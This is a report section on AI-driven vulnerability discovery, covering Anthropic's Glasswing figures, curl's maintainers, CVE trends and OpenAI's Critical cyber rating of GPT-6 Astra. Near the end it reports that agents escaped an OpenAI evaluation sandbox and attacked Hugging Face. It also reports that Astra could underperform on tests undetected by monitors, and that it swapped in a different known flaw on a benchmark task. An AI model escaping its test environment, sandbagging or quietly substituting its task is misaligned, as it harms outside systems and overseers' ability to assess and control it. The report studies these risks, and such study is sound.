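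The budget is harder to define, because giving every model the same number of runs favours expensive models, while giving each the same amount of money lets cheap ones try many more times. Suppose a strong model has a 50% chance of finding a flaw in one run, and a weak model has a 2% chance but costs a fiftieth as much. For the same money, the weak model gets 50 runs and has a 64% chance of finding the flaw at least once, provided the runs are independent. But if each run also produces two false reports, reviewers have to read a hundred of them, so the budget should include their time as well as the computing.

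## Checking, reporting and fixing what the models find

Even when a model is right nine times in ten, people still have to confirm each flaw, tell the developers, write a fix and get it to users. These steps have not become easier as quickly as searching has. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic's models had produced 37,966 suspected flaws in open-source software, and developers had fixed 629. Most of the others had not yet had an outside check.

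### From candidate to fix

Each suspected flaw, or candidate, has to pass through several stages before it makes anyone safer.

| Step | What it involves | Who usually does it or pays for it |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduce | Trigger the flaw again and confirm the cause | The finder |
| Remove duplicates | Compare it with other findings, public records and recent fixes | The finder, then the maintainer |
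| Judge severity | Work out what an attacker could gain, and under which settings | The finder, then the maintainer |
| Report | Write the flaw up and send it privately | The finder |
| Patch | Write a fix that removes the cause without breaking the program | The maintainer, often a volunteer |
| Release | Ship the fix, sometimes for several older versions too | The project, then everyone who has to install it |
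| Publish | Issue a CVE record or advisory, and later the details | The maintainer or a body that issues records, and the finder |

Anthropic has engaged six outside security firms for the early steps. The firms reproduce each candidate vulnerability, decide whether it is real and how severe it is, and write the report. The early steps also include checking whether a fix already exists. Anthropic sends other findings straight to the maintainers without this independent review, sometimes because the maintainers have asked for all findings. The maintainers then have to verify the findings as well as repair the software.

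Most of the funding Anthropic has announced is credit for using its model. It committed up to $100 million in usage credits for Mythos Preview and donated $4 million to open-source organisations, with $2.5 million going to Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation. The two sums are not strictly comparable, because partners can use the credits to write fixes as well as find vulnerabilities. But a volunteer who maintains a small library may receive a dozen reports without getting any of this money.

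### Project Glasswing from May to November 2026

Anthropic's first update on Project Glasswing, dated 22 May 2026, covers two searches. About 50 partners had used Mythos Preview, mostly on their own software, and together with Anthropic had found more than ten thousand flaws that they rated high or critical. Anthropic gives only totals and a few examples for the partners, because most of the flaws were still secret. Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself, and for these it publishes a count at each step.

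| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed, mostly by outside firms | 1,752 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 (90.6%) | 6,009 (94.2%) |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Reported without independent review | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

The two confirmation rates cover different ranges of severity. In May, Mythos Preview had rated 6,202 of its candidates high or critical, and all 1,752 in the review came from that group. The 90.6% rate therefore does not apply to the nearly 17,000 candidates it rated lower. The November rate covers every level of severity.

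Anthropic estimated in May that the 6,202 candidates included nearly 3,900 real flaws of high or critical severity. This assumes that the candidates already reviewed were typical of the rest. If the firms had started with the most convincing ones, the share confirmed should have fallen as they worked through the list. It rose instead, but the later figure covers all severities, so the rise does not establish that the reviewed candidates were typical.

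Anthropic also defines "confirmed as real" broadly. The category includes flaws that somebody had already reported and flaws that the maintainer is unlikely to fix, such as a bug that only causes harm in a situation the developers never promised to protect against. The outside firms confirm flaws before the maintainer has seen the report. Anthropic acknowledges that the number of patches is a more reliable measure of impact, though a slow one.

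The confirmation rate also excludes most of the reports that maintainers receive. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) quotes Anthropic's announcement of 8 October that it remained "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings". By then it had sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who had asked to receive them in bulk. On 2 November it put the total at 3,225, because it had stopped counting duplicates of its own findings and some reports that it had withdrawn. Roughly a third of the unverified reports were therefore probably repeats or mistakes. Maintainers who received the same finding twice had to work out that both reports described one bug.

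Garrity's latest review of the public ledger, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), is much harsher. He counts 217 findings marked as fixed, only 15 more than in September, and about 1,650 marked as duplicates. But the ledger lags behind the dashboard, where patched findings rose from 421 to 629 over roughly the same period. Garrity also asks how the confirmation rate could rise while duplicates and withdrawals accumulated. One reason is that Anthropic counts a duplicate of a real flaw as real.

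Garrity has found 442 CVE records that credit Anthropic, and evidence that attackers have exploited two of the flaws. The small number exploited is weak evidence for his view that Anthropic exaggerated the danger, because private reporting is supposed to get a fix out before attackers learn of the flaw. A better test would compare how often attackers exploit these flaws and flaws of similar severity, in similar software, that other people found and reported in the same period.

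In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier objected that developers had patched almost none of the flaws and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without providing the details. When Anthropic published the May figures, developers had patched 75 of the 530 high- and critical-severity flaws reported to them. Anthropic pointed out that many reports were less than 90 days old and that some developers fix flaws without announcing it. It also conceded that its reports were adding to maintainers' workload, and that some maintainers had asked it to slow down to give them time to write patches.

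It gives the average time to patch a serious flaw as two weeks. That average can only include flaws that developers have patched, so it leaves out the ones that have been waiting longest.

### How well the model judges severity

People use severity ratings to decide which findings to look at first. In April, Carlini and colleagues reported that human experts had chosen exactly the same severity as the model in 89% of 198 reports. The May update looks less favourable. Of the 1,752 findings the model had rated high or critical, reviewers agreed that 1,094 (62.4%) were real and belonged in one of those two categories. Excluding findings that turned out to be false raises the share to 69%.

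The figures measure different things. Reviewers who check only the findings a model rated highly will mainly catch ratings that were too high, and none that were too low. Agreement can also look better if the sample contains many easy cases, or if the experts see the model's rating before choosing their own. The May figure is more useful for planning a search. Of every ten findings the model rates as serious, reviewers can expect about one to be false and about three to be real but less serious.

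Even the reviewers' ratings are provisional, since the maintainers know best how people use the program. Anthropic's policy is generally to defer to the maintainers in a disagreement, with an exception for flaws that attackers are already exploiting.

### Why some programmes get more fixed

Lbath and colleagues compare how many reported flaws developers fixed in nine cases. They divide the programmes into those that are part of the developers' own routine, those that send a limited number of carefully checked reports, and those that send reports in bulk.

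| Programme | Type | Reported | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz, within 90 days | Part of the routine | 23,907 | 71% |
| Project Zero, 2019 to 2021 | Curated | 376 | 93% |
| Big Sleep | Curated | 87 | 94% |
| FuzzingBrain | Curated | 62 | 58% |
| syzbot, within 90 days | Bulk | 8,387 | 26% |
| Patch the Planet | Bulk | 2,118 | 24% |
| Anthropic, after a firm's review | Bulk | 1,871 | 25% |
| Anthropic, sent directly | Bulk | 3,216 | 5% |
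| XBOW on HackerOne | Bulk | 1,060 | 12% |

Syzbot is the automated fuzzing service for the Linux kernel. Patch the Planet is a programme run by Trail of Bits. The survey and the dashboard have the same total for Anthropic's reports, but their breakdowns differ by nine.

Sending fewer, better reports probably gets more flaws fixed, but the table cannot prove it, as Lbath and colleagues acknowledge, because its figures cover different periods. OSS-Fuzz and syzbot count fixes within 90 days of each report, whereas the other figures count all fixes up to a certain date. Anthropic's total more than tripled between May and November, so many of its reports were still new. Developers had had Project Zero's reports for between a few weeks and three years.

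Project Zero often reports to large companies with paid security teams, while many of Anthropic's reports go to volunteers. Syzbot reports kernel crashes of all kinds, including harmless ones that developers may reasonably leave for later. XBOW's total includes flaws that companies already knew about and reports they rejected.

The two rows for Anthropic make the fairest comparison, because the company, the models and the closing date are the same. Developers had fixed the flaws in 25% of the reviewed reports and 5% of the direct ones. Review may have helped by removing false reports and explaining the real flaws more clearly. But Anthropic also prioritises serious flaws for review, and developers tend to fix those first. Many of the direct reports may also be more recent. To isolate the effect of review, Anthropic would have to choose at random which of a set of similar findings to review,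 then send them all on the same day.

Supplying a fix may also help. According to Lbath and colleagues, maintainers merged 69% of the patches that Patch the Planet submitted, but only 24% of its reports had led to a fix. The programme may have written patches for the easier or more important flaws, so the patches may not account for the whole difference.

Companies that search their own code avoid much of this delay. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, whereas Opus 4.6 had found 22 for an earlier version. Anthropic's scanning product for businesses helped customers patch more than 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks. Anthropic attributes this largely to the customers owning the code. They didn't have to persuade someone else that a flaw was real, and they could pay staff to fix it.

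### What curl's maintainers received

Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, reported on his blog that only about 5% of the vulnerability reports the project received in 2025 described a real vulnerability. Curl was then paying a bounty for valid reports. A language model can write a plausible report for almost nothing, so even a small chance of payment makes it worthwhile to submit guesses. Curl ended the paid bounty in January 2026.

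In the following months the reports improved. Willison quotes Stenberg describing a change from "an AI slop tsunami" to a flood of ordinary security reports, many of them very good. Stenberg was spending hours on them every day. Another open-source maintainer said the same change happened within about a month. Good reports help protect users, but they may take even more of a maintainer's time than false ones because the vulnerabilities they describe have to be patched.

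Mythos Preview's report on curl arrived in May and listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities (Stenberg, 2026, *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*). Curl's security team spent several hours on them and accepted one, which was of low severity. Three were false positives about limits that curl's documentation already described. The fifth was a real bug but not a security problem, so the usual summary of one flaw and four false alarms is slightly too harsh.

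Security Affairs' *The world’s most “Dangerous” AI, Anthropic’s Mythos, found only one flaw* quotes Stenberg as saying that the excitement about the model had been "primarily marketing". He saw no evidence that it found more advanced problems than earlier tools had. According to the model's own report, curl is among the most heavily fuzzed and audited C programs in existence.

The list may have been this short because curl had few flaws left or because the search missed some. Later fixes suggest that the search missed some. On 14 October, curl released version 8.23.0 with fixes for 22 vulnerabilities, a few weeks earlier than planned because one of them was serious, according to *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (Stenberg, 2026). Some of the 22 may have been in code written since May, but it is unlikely that all of them were. Finding only one flaw in a well-audited program is therefore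 poor evidence that few remain.

Since 26 October, curl has asked people to report flaws of low or medium severity openly, on its public GitHub page, and has kept only high and critical ones private. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, explains that over 90% of recent submissions had quickly proved to be below high severity. Private handling takes extra work because the team has to hide the discussion and the fix and coordinate the announcement. Under the new rule, attackers can read about a minor flaw before a fix exists. The rule also relies on reporters to judge severity correctly, although anyone in doubt can still ask the team privately.

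Curl then joined OSS Scanner, Anthropic's new service for open-source projects, modelled on OSS-Fuzz. A project signs up, Anthropic scans the code from time to time, and the maintainers sort through the results themselves. Stenberg reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that a curl maintainer applied at the end of October and that the first automated message arrived early on 5 November. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Stenberg said the next day that he had 45 reports.

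VulnCheck looked at 34 of these reports a few days later. Curl had decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities, confirmed 6 as low-severity vulnerabilities and not yet judged the other 9. About a quarter of the 25 reports it had judged were genuine. Even if the other 9 all prove genuine, the share will be 44% of the 34.

That is far below the 94.2% on Anthropic's dashboard, but the two figures measure different things. No outside firm had reviewed curl's reports first, and curl has been searched so thoroughly that a larger share of new findings is likely to be false. Stenberg's team also doesn't count behaviour that curl's documentation already warns about as a vulnerability, whereas a security firm might count it as a real flaw that the maintainers will not fix. Lbath and colleagues give a much higher figure, 97%, for wolfSSL, an encryption library. Estimating a model's precision therefore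 requires results from several projects, with verdicts from both maintainers and reviewers.

Other bounty programmes have also had to adapt. In 2026, Google's programme for open-source software and GitHub's programme began to require proof with each report, but Lbath and colleagues found no measurement of whether this had helped. Google has also suspended its rewards for open-source flaws. Without payment, people have less reason to send guesses, but skilled researchers also have less reason to report real flaws.

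### Several people finding the same flaw

Outsiders rediscover about 5.7% of privately held flaws in a year, according to the older estimate, which implies only about a 1.4% chance of rediscovery during a 90-day disclosure period. If the yearly rate rose to 50%, that chance would be about 16%. Nobody has measured the current rate, but several recent cases suggest that the older estimate is too low for flaws that models can find.

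In one case, AISLE found a flaw in OpenSSL, the library that contained Heartbleed, and supplied a fix well before Anthropic reported the same flaw, according to VulnCheck. The only harm was wasted effort, including the time OpenSSL's maintainers needed to recognise the second report as a duplicate.

In a worse case from October 2026, three parties reported the same flaw in PHP, a language that many websites use, within six weeks, and attackers tried to exploit it before the agreed period of secrecy had ended. Lbath and colleagues list such duplicate reports as an unsolved problem. A maintainer may have promised each finder a different publication date, and the finders may not know about one another. Users are usually safest if the flaw is published as soon as a fix can be ready, but that can break the agreement with the other finders.

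The Linux kernel's developers go further, with a rule that people should treat a bug found with a language model as public. Such a bug therefore does not go through the private security list in the usual way. This avoids weeks of secrecy about something that others can probably find, and lets any developer help fix it. But models, harnesses and budgets differ. If a flaw took a restricted model and a thousand runs to find, announcing it at once could give attackers something they would not have found for months.

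### Fixes that show attackers where to look

Even if a vulnerability stays secret until it is patched, the patch can reveal it, and an open-source project normally publishes the fix in its code before most users have the new version. Working out an attack from a patch used to take a skilled person days or weeks, which gave users some time to update.

Models have shortened the time between a public fix and a working exploit, at least in demonstrations. Mythos Preview wrote exploits for browser engines within hours, starting from public fixes. The open-weight GLM 5.3 developed attacks on six releases of Firefox using only information that was public when each release came out. Lbath and colleagues cite both results, along with an earlier finding that a patch in large organisations can take more than six months to reach 90% of the machines that need it.

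Developers can't solve this by holding back the explanation. Anthropic's policy is generally to wait 45 days after a patch before publishing full technical details. The delay gives users time to install the patch before attackers can read the write-up, but it offers much less protection against an attacker whose model can reconstruct the flaw from the patch. Some projects also announce a flaw some time after fixing it, so attackers who watch the code can learn about it before users who rely on the announcements. Stenberg says that information is public in curl's code early on, but that other tools and databases only pick it up when the project announces it, perhaps several weeks later.

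Quick automatic updates help more than secrecy here. In one study, updates reached half of the vulnerable computers in 27 days for programs that updated silently, compared with 41 days for programs that users updated by hand. Developers can also deploy a fix before publishing its code, but this is difficult for open-source projects because they develop their code in public.

### What has changed in the public records

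If models were already changing security, the effects should show up in records that no AI company controls. Lbath and colleagues examined more than 300,000 CVE records. The number of new records rose from 39,638 in January to October 2025 to 89,749 in the same months of 2026. The monthly number rose from 4,302 in January 2026 to 16,949 in October.

The more recently reported flaws also look more serious. The share rated high or critical rose from 46% in 2025 to 56% in July to October 2026. It also rose when the researchers compared the same issuers and the same types of flaw. Among bugs whose age the researchers could determine, serious ones at least ten years old turned up 6 to 11 times as often as in 2025. Outside the Linux kernel, they could determine the bug's age for only 2 to 3% of records.

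It is harder to say how much of the increase came from language models. Records crediting an AI system with the discovery rose from 268 in 2025 to 2,290 between January and October 2026, when they were still under 3% of the total. The true share is probably much higher, because most records name no tool. Some of the increase may have other causes, such as changes in who issues records and how readily. Six issuers account for two-thirds of the increase: GitHub, VulnCheck, Oracle, the Linux kernel, Chrome and Microsoft. Low-quality submissions are unlikely to explain the rise Epoch AI found, because it limited its count to 21 large organisations to exclude them.

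Between January and October 2026, the records credited 10,326 different people or groups with finding flaws, up from 3,987 a year earlier, and 70% of the credits went to finders whom no earlier record had named. Yet the number of records that companies and projects issue for their own software grew faster than the number from outside researchers. Lbath and colleagues infer that code owners have benefited most so far, which fits the experience of Mozilla and of Anthropic's business customers.

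Repair times have barely changed. At the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that passes researchers' findings to software companies and gives them 120 days to respond, the median time from report to release was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. Chrome's developers fixed bugs reported by outsiders in a median of 44 days in 2025 and 36 to 45 days in 2026. When the report named an AI system, they took 16 to 26 days.

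These medians include only flaws that were fixed, so they could stay flat while thousands of others went unfixed, as long as developers kept repairing the same number in the same time. None of the reports in the Zero Day Initiative's sample credits an AI system, so its figures show only that the increase in new findings has not yet much delayed fixes for ordinary reports. The median for the latest quarter was 148 days, but it covers only 28 fixed cases in six weeks.

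Attacks haven't clearly sped up either. The US cybersecurity agency CISA catalogues flaws that it knows attackers have used. Among those added within 90 days of their CVE record, the median delay was 2 to 5 days in every year since 2022. Between 24% and 30% were added on or before the day of the record, with no trend. Public exploit code appeared slightly later in 2026 than before, at a median of 5 days after the record.

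Figures from the security company Mandiant seem to contradict this, but most of the change they show must have had a cause other than language models. The average time from patch to first known attack fell from 63 days in 2018 and 2019 to an estimated minus 7 days in 2025, which means that attacks came before the patch on average. It had already fallen to 5 days by 2023, before language models were finding vulnerabilities in real software.

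Lbath and colleagues think the records could mean either that defenders have absorbed many more findings without slowing down, or that attackers are not yet using these systems widely, or at least not in ways that show up in the catalogues. The demonstrations of exploits within hours are good evidence of what a model can do, but they can't show how often real attackers do it.

### Claims that outsiders can check and claims they cannot

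Models produce so many findings that totals have become a popular form of advertising. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, has claimed 14,090 findings from its project NOVA without naming the flaws. The number may be correct, but without names, outsiders can't look up CVE records, ask maintainers whether the flaws were real, or spot duplicates. They also can't judge whether the flaws are in software that millions of people use or in abandoned projects.

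In November, Anthropic corrected its figures after discovering that it had counted well over a thousand findings twice, even though it had a public ledger, outside reviewers and a stated method. A total published without such a record could contain a similar error, and nobody outside the company would know. Companies can make even unnamed findings partly checkable. Publishing hashes, as Anthropic does, would commit a company to its claims until it can release the names, and a breakdown by project and severity would show readers what kind of search it was.

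GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open-source code, took nearly the opposite approach in a pilot, cutting thousands of raw findings down to 99 reports. People can read that many, and they can confirm or reject each one if it names a project and describes a flaw. But heavy filtering may discard real flaws, and nobody can tell from the remaining reports how many were lost. A tester could estimate the number by having experts check a random sample of the discarded findings.

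Both the final 99 and the thousands of raw findings are useful for measuring ability. The final 99 are the better guide to what the whole system can deliver to a maintainer. The raw findings show how much sorting the model's output still needs, which a count of successful reports would not show.

### What a tester owes the people who receive the reports

Anyone who tests an agent on real software has obligations before the first run. Anthropic searches closed-source software only when authorised. The agent should work on an isolated copy of the program, because a system that can find vulnerabilities may also find one in its test environment, as happened at OpenAI in July 2026. The tester should also have reviewers ready. Curl's team needed hours to review five findings, so a search that produces thousands will need a budget for reviewers as well as computing. If the reviewers can handle only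 a hundred findings, it makes sense to search fewer projects.

Lbath and colleagues advise finders to confirm each report before sending it to maintainers and to include a proposed fix. Under Anthropic's policy, the report should also state that an AI system found the flaw and label any patch that a model wrote. Anthropic also promises to agree on a pace with the maintainers before sending many reports to one project. The policy describes human review as the general rule, but by November, 63% of Anthropic's reports had gone out without independent review. Where maintainers asked for raw findings, that was their choice, but a tester shouldn't treat a lack of response as consent.

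The tester has to follow up after sending the report. Anthropic's usual deadline is 90 days, with 14 more if the developers are making progress and ask for time. When attackers are already exploiting a critical flaw, the target is 7 days. If a maintainer does not answer within 30 days, the company aims to bring in an outside coordinator, who may know another way to reach the project or whether someone else has reported the same flaw. Someone who understands the program also needs to check any patches the finder supplied, because some patches in DARPA's contest were faulty.

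Lbath and colleagues want finders to state in their published results how many targets they searched and how many reports they sent. They also want CVE records to name the tool that found the flaw, which would make it possible to measure how much of the rise in records is due to AI. Publishing rejections and duplicates would also help, as would updating the figures after maintainers have decided on the reports, because the first count is usually the most flattering. The survey recommends that funders spend more on review, patches and fixes for older versions than on finding further flaws.

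## Zero-day ability as a release threshold at OpenAI

A company that builds a model capable of finding software flaws has to decide who may use it, because some users would use it to attack software. OpenAI makes this decision under a policy that explicitly mentions zero-day exploits. In September 2026, it concluded for the first time that a model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached the policy's top level of cyber ability. Two days later, it began releasing the model with restrictions.

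### High and Critical

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers abilities that could cause severe harm, meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model counts as High in cybersecurity if it removes the bottlenecks that now limit the scale of attacks, by automating either whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets" or the discovery and exploitation of "operationally relevant vulnerabilities". Neither criterion requires the vulnerabilities to be previously unknown.

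A model reaches Critical if it can do either of two things. The first is to find and develop "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels in many hardened real-world ...", using tools but without human intervention. The second is to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. Business Standard's *OpenAI says upcoming Astra model requires stronger safety guardrails* wrongly presents both abilities as required.

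OpenAI has not always drawn the line between High and Critical in the same place. In December 2025, it said High meant models that could develop "working zero-day remote exploits against well-defended systems" or give real help with complex, stealthy intrusions. On that reading, exploiting unknown flaws can already qualify a model as High, and Critical differs mainly in requiring exploits for more systems and a wider range of severities, without human help.

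OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it releases a model rated High. It also needs them during development if the model is rated Critical, and it must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

These rules come from version 2 of the framework, dated 15 April 2025. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced in August 2026 that the company would "evolve" the framework, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that a rewrite was already in progress. But OpenAI's announcement two weeks later declaring Astra Critical still linked to the April 2025 version. OpenAI does not appear to have published a replacement by mid-November, so version 2 is probably still in force.

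### What would meet the Critical definition

The framework gives no numbers for the first route to Critical and leaves most of its terms undefined. A tester could make those terms measurable as follows.

| Term | What it leaves open | A test result that would meet it |
|---|---|---|
| "Functional" | Whether a crash is enough | An attack that gains control or protected data, and works again on a fresh copy |
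| "Zero-day" | Whether a near copy of a public flaw counts | Maintainers confirm that they did not know about the flaw |
| "All severity levels" | Who rates the flaws, and whether minor ones matter | Exploits for flaws that maintainers rate from low to critical |
| "Many" | How many systems, and how many failures | Success on most of about 20 varied products, listed before the test |
| "Hardened" | Which defences the target must have | Success against the latest official release with its normal protections on |
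| "Critical systems" | Whether popular consumer software counts | Targets that hospitals, banks or power companies depend on |
| "Without human intervention" | Whether people may choose the target or correct the model | People supply the target and the goal, then only supervise for safety and check the result |

"All severity levels" makes more sense as a requirement that the model's exploits reach the highest severity than as a literal requirement that they cover every level. A model that could take over any machine would be just as dangerous if it ignored trivial flaws.

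The number of systems matters more. If a model broke into two out of two random systems, its true success rate on such systems could plausibly be as low as 22%. Eighteen successes out of 20 would make a rate below about 70% unlikely. Listing the targets beforehand also prevents a company from reporting only the searches that worked.

OpenAI relies on judgement rather than a fixed formula of this kind. Its automated tests can have "indicative thresholds", scores that suggest a model may have reached a level, and experts then investigate further. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews all the evidence and makes a recommendation, OpenAI's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the decision. Judgement can allow for the possibility that a model reached a score partly by remembering published answers, but it makes the decision harder for outsiders to check. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra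 System Card* (2026) gives an indicative threshold for each of its main biology tests but not for its cyber tests.

### From High to Critical in seven months

GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. Two months earlier, the company had announced that it would plan as though every new model might reach that level, so the label did not necessarily mean that tests had proved the model was that capable. OpenAI also rated later models High, including GPT-5.6 Sol, the model it mainly compared with Astra.

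On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical level for Astra. It had reached this conclusion the night before, after a few days of tests and expert assessments. Failing to rule out an ability takes less evidence than proving it, but OpenAI immediately paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet new security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent.

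OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, announced that Astra had met the threshold in further tests. OpenAI said Astra could find unknown flaws and exploit them "across many well-protected systems", wording that follows the first route in the definition.

### What the benchmarks could show

By then, OpenAI had stopped using CVE-Bench and its own capture-the-flag puzzles because its models had reached top scores on both. One replacement was ExploitBench, which has 41 known flaws in Chrome's V8 engine. The agent gets each flaw's description and fix, and earns partial credit for each step towards running its own code in the engine. Astra scored 100% even at the lowest reasoning setting.

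OpenAI suspects that training-data contamination inflated this score. In one task, Astra could not exploit the flaw it had been given, CVE-2023-6702. It then recalled a different published V8 flaw, CVE-2024-0517, and successfully used that to run its code.

OpenAI therefore built another version of ExploitBench from 20 serious V8 flaws published between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two zero-day vulnerabilities during the test. But ExploitBench tests the engine without the rest of the browser and its defences.

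Astra scored 42.4% on ExploitGym, which has 869 known flaws in ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux kernel, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. A perfect score on one exploit benchmark does not mean that the model can exploit any flaw it is given.

Sandbox Bench, an internal test, is closer to the Critical definition. It has 22 capture-the-flag challenges based on software that runs other programs, reads files or controls outgoing network traffic. The agent gets the source code, and all but one of the vulnerabilities were previously unknown. Astra succeeded on 10 of the 22 targets and GPT-5.6 Sol on one. Astra's successes included four of the five targets that run other programs and five of the 14 that read files. OpenAI chose the kinds of software it uses itself, to learn which defences to strengthen, so the result is not an estimate for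 software in general.

### The searches of a browser and an operating system

The strongest evidence for Critical came from searches that OpenAI's experts supervised. The experts gave Astra source code, working copies of the programs, common research tools, and a prompt stating the goal. Astra ran in OpenAI's standard coding harness with web access and up to 64 subagents (helper copies of the model). The experts could step in for safety and check the results, but could not suggest ideas or steer the research.

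One target was a widely used browser. After 29 hours, Astra had found several unknown vulnerabilities and combined them into an attack that escaped the browser's sandbox. The experts then discovered that this copy lacked some of the protections in the public release, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to that release, which took another 12 hours. If all 64 subagents had worked for the full 41 hours, they would have used about 2,600 agent-hours, but OpenAI doesn't report the cost.

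The model received very little human help. The experts told it that it had to attack a different version, which a fully independent attacker would have had to find out, but they did not tell it how. The result therefore fits most reasonable readings of "without human intervention".

The other target was the kernel of a hardened operating system. Within 12 hours, Astra found several unknown flaws and built an exploit that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. OpenAI's announcement describes an exploit that combined several vulnerabilities, but the system card, published two days later, describes one that used a single vulnerability. Either way, the attacker must already have an account on the machine, so the exploit is less alarming than one that allows a remote takeover.

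OpenAI has reported the flaws to the maintainers but withheld the products' names, so outsiders cannot yet judge how well defended the targets were. The system card also omits how many products were tried and how many searches failed. Two successes against hardened software are impressive, but they are weak evidence that the model could succeed against "many" such targets.

### Irregular's results

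OpenAI also had Irregular test Astra. In Irregular's FrontierCyber benchmark, the model attacks current software and devices that contain no planted flaws. It may use a known vulnerability or a new one, so a success does not always involve a zero-day. In CyScenarioBench, the model has to carry out a multi-stage attack and recover from its own mistakes.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
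| FrontierCyber, all 226 challenges | 34 solved | 86 solved |
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite (7 challenges) | None | None |
| CyScenarioBench, average success | 27% | 59% |

Irregular sorted the FrontierCyber challenges by expected difficulty, but its predictions were not very accurate. GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones, and Astra did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones. The overall gain is therefore more informative than the results for any one difficulty level.

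Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes vulnerabilities that Astra found, including a memory flaw in a widely used open-source database that let an attacker on the network run commands on the server. On an up-to-date mobile device, the model found that an app with permission to read text messages could also change or delete them. It also took control of the process running a common browser's JavaScript engine, but Irregular had switched off the browser's sandbox.

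Irregular reports no successful attack on a fully hardened target. This does not contradict OpenAI's browser result, since the two tests used different targets and set-ups, and OpenAI's search ran for 41 hours with many subagents. But it means that the main evidence on hardened systems comes from OpenAI and has not been independently confirmed.

The results show that Astra can turn unknown flaws into working exploits with almost no human help. They are weaker evidence that it can do so in "many" hardened systems. OpenAI lists attacks on industrial controls and international finance among those it fears, but the system card reports no zero-day search of either kind of system. The Critical label is a sensible precaution, since wrongly withholding it could do more harm than wrongly applying it, but it is a much less certain measure of how widely Astra could break into critical systems.

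A below-threshold result would need even more caution, because when OpenAI instructed Astra to do badly on tests, it could sometimes do so without the company's monitors noticing. To account for this, the framework lets evaluators assume the highest ability that the evidence doesn't rule out.

### What followed for access

The Critical finding delayed Astra's public release but did not prevent it. OpenAI began the release on 3 September and initially limited advanced cyber work to a small group of testers. Approved defenders would then get access through the Daybreak Blue programme. Other users can do defensive work such as reviewing code, but OpenAI blocks large-scale vulnerability searches by agents and the development of exploits that chain several flaws.

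In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 2.4% of requests to create a proof-of-concept exploit under the normal restrictions and 92% under Daybreak Blue. A defender often needs such an exploit to show a maintainer that a flaw is serious, but an attacker could use the same exploit. OpenAI often cannot tell the purpose from the request alone, so it relies on checking who the user is.

The model also refused 91.5% of cyber requests written to trick it into helping, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI ran this test without the separate filters and monitoring it uses with the public model.

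It is harder to tell whether OpenAI followed its own rule about halting development. The company paused some training for two weeks and did not restart its largest training run until 28 August, but it continued testing and smaller-scale training. It then judged its new safeguards sufficient for release. The framework has no standard for Critical-level safeguards that outsiders could use to check that judgement, and OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached this level. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of version 2, had already objected that "it's very unclear what level of assurance would suffice" for safeguards at the High level.

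OpenAI has since held back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, until it meets the company's safety standards. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes one safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before release.

### Other thresholds and the UK's network tests

Other developers give zero-days a different role. The cyber threshold in Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 depends on whether a model would help attackers enough with high-impact attacks to add harm on a severe scale, so a model could cross it without finding any unknown flaws. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of 2025 set no formal cyber threshold, but listed cyber operations as an area to investigate, with the discovery of new zero-day exploit chains as one example. Lbath and colleagues point out that companies mostly assess their own thresholds.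 The UK's AI Security Institute provides an outside check by testing models on simulated networks, where an agent must complete many steps to reach a goal. Testers can measure how far the agent gets, which gives more detail than recording only success or failure. These tests are more relevant to OpenAI's second route to Critical, the ability to carry out a whole attack, than to the first.

### Why the test itself has to be secure

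The agents that used an unknown flaw to escape an OpenAI evaluation in July 2026 went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and other targets. Astra was not involved. The incident shows a problem specific to tests of this ability: testers cannot patch undiscovered flaws in the test environment.

Irregular tested Astra without access to the public internet. For ExploitGym, OpenAI used an updated version that keeps the agent offline and prevents it from installing extra software. These limits can lower a score, because a real attacker could download tools and look up documentation. OpenAI allowed web access in its searches for browser and kernel vulnerabilities, which experts supervised, so those searches gave a fuller picture of the model's ability but carried more risk.

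After the July incident, OpenAI rearranged its research systems so that a single break-in should not give an agent a route to the internet. It also added automated monitoring, which uses about 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors. The company aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. Staff then have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, or they are expected to stop the work. An agent can do a lot in an hour, so this monitoring can limit the damage but cannot replace isolation.

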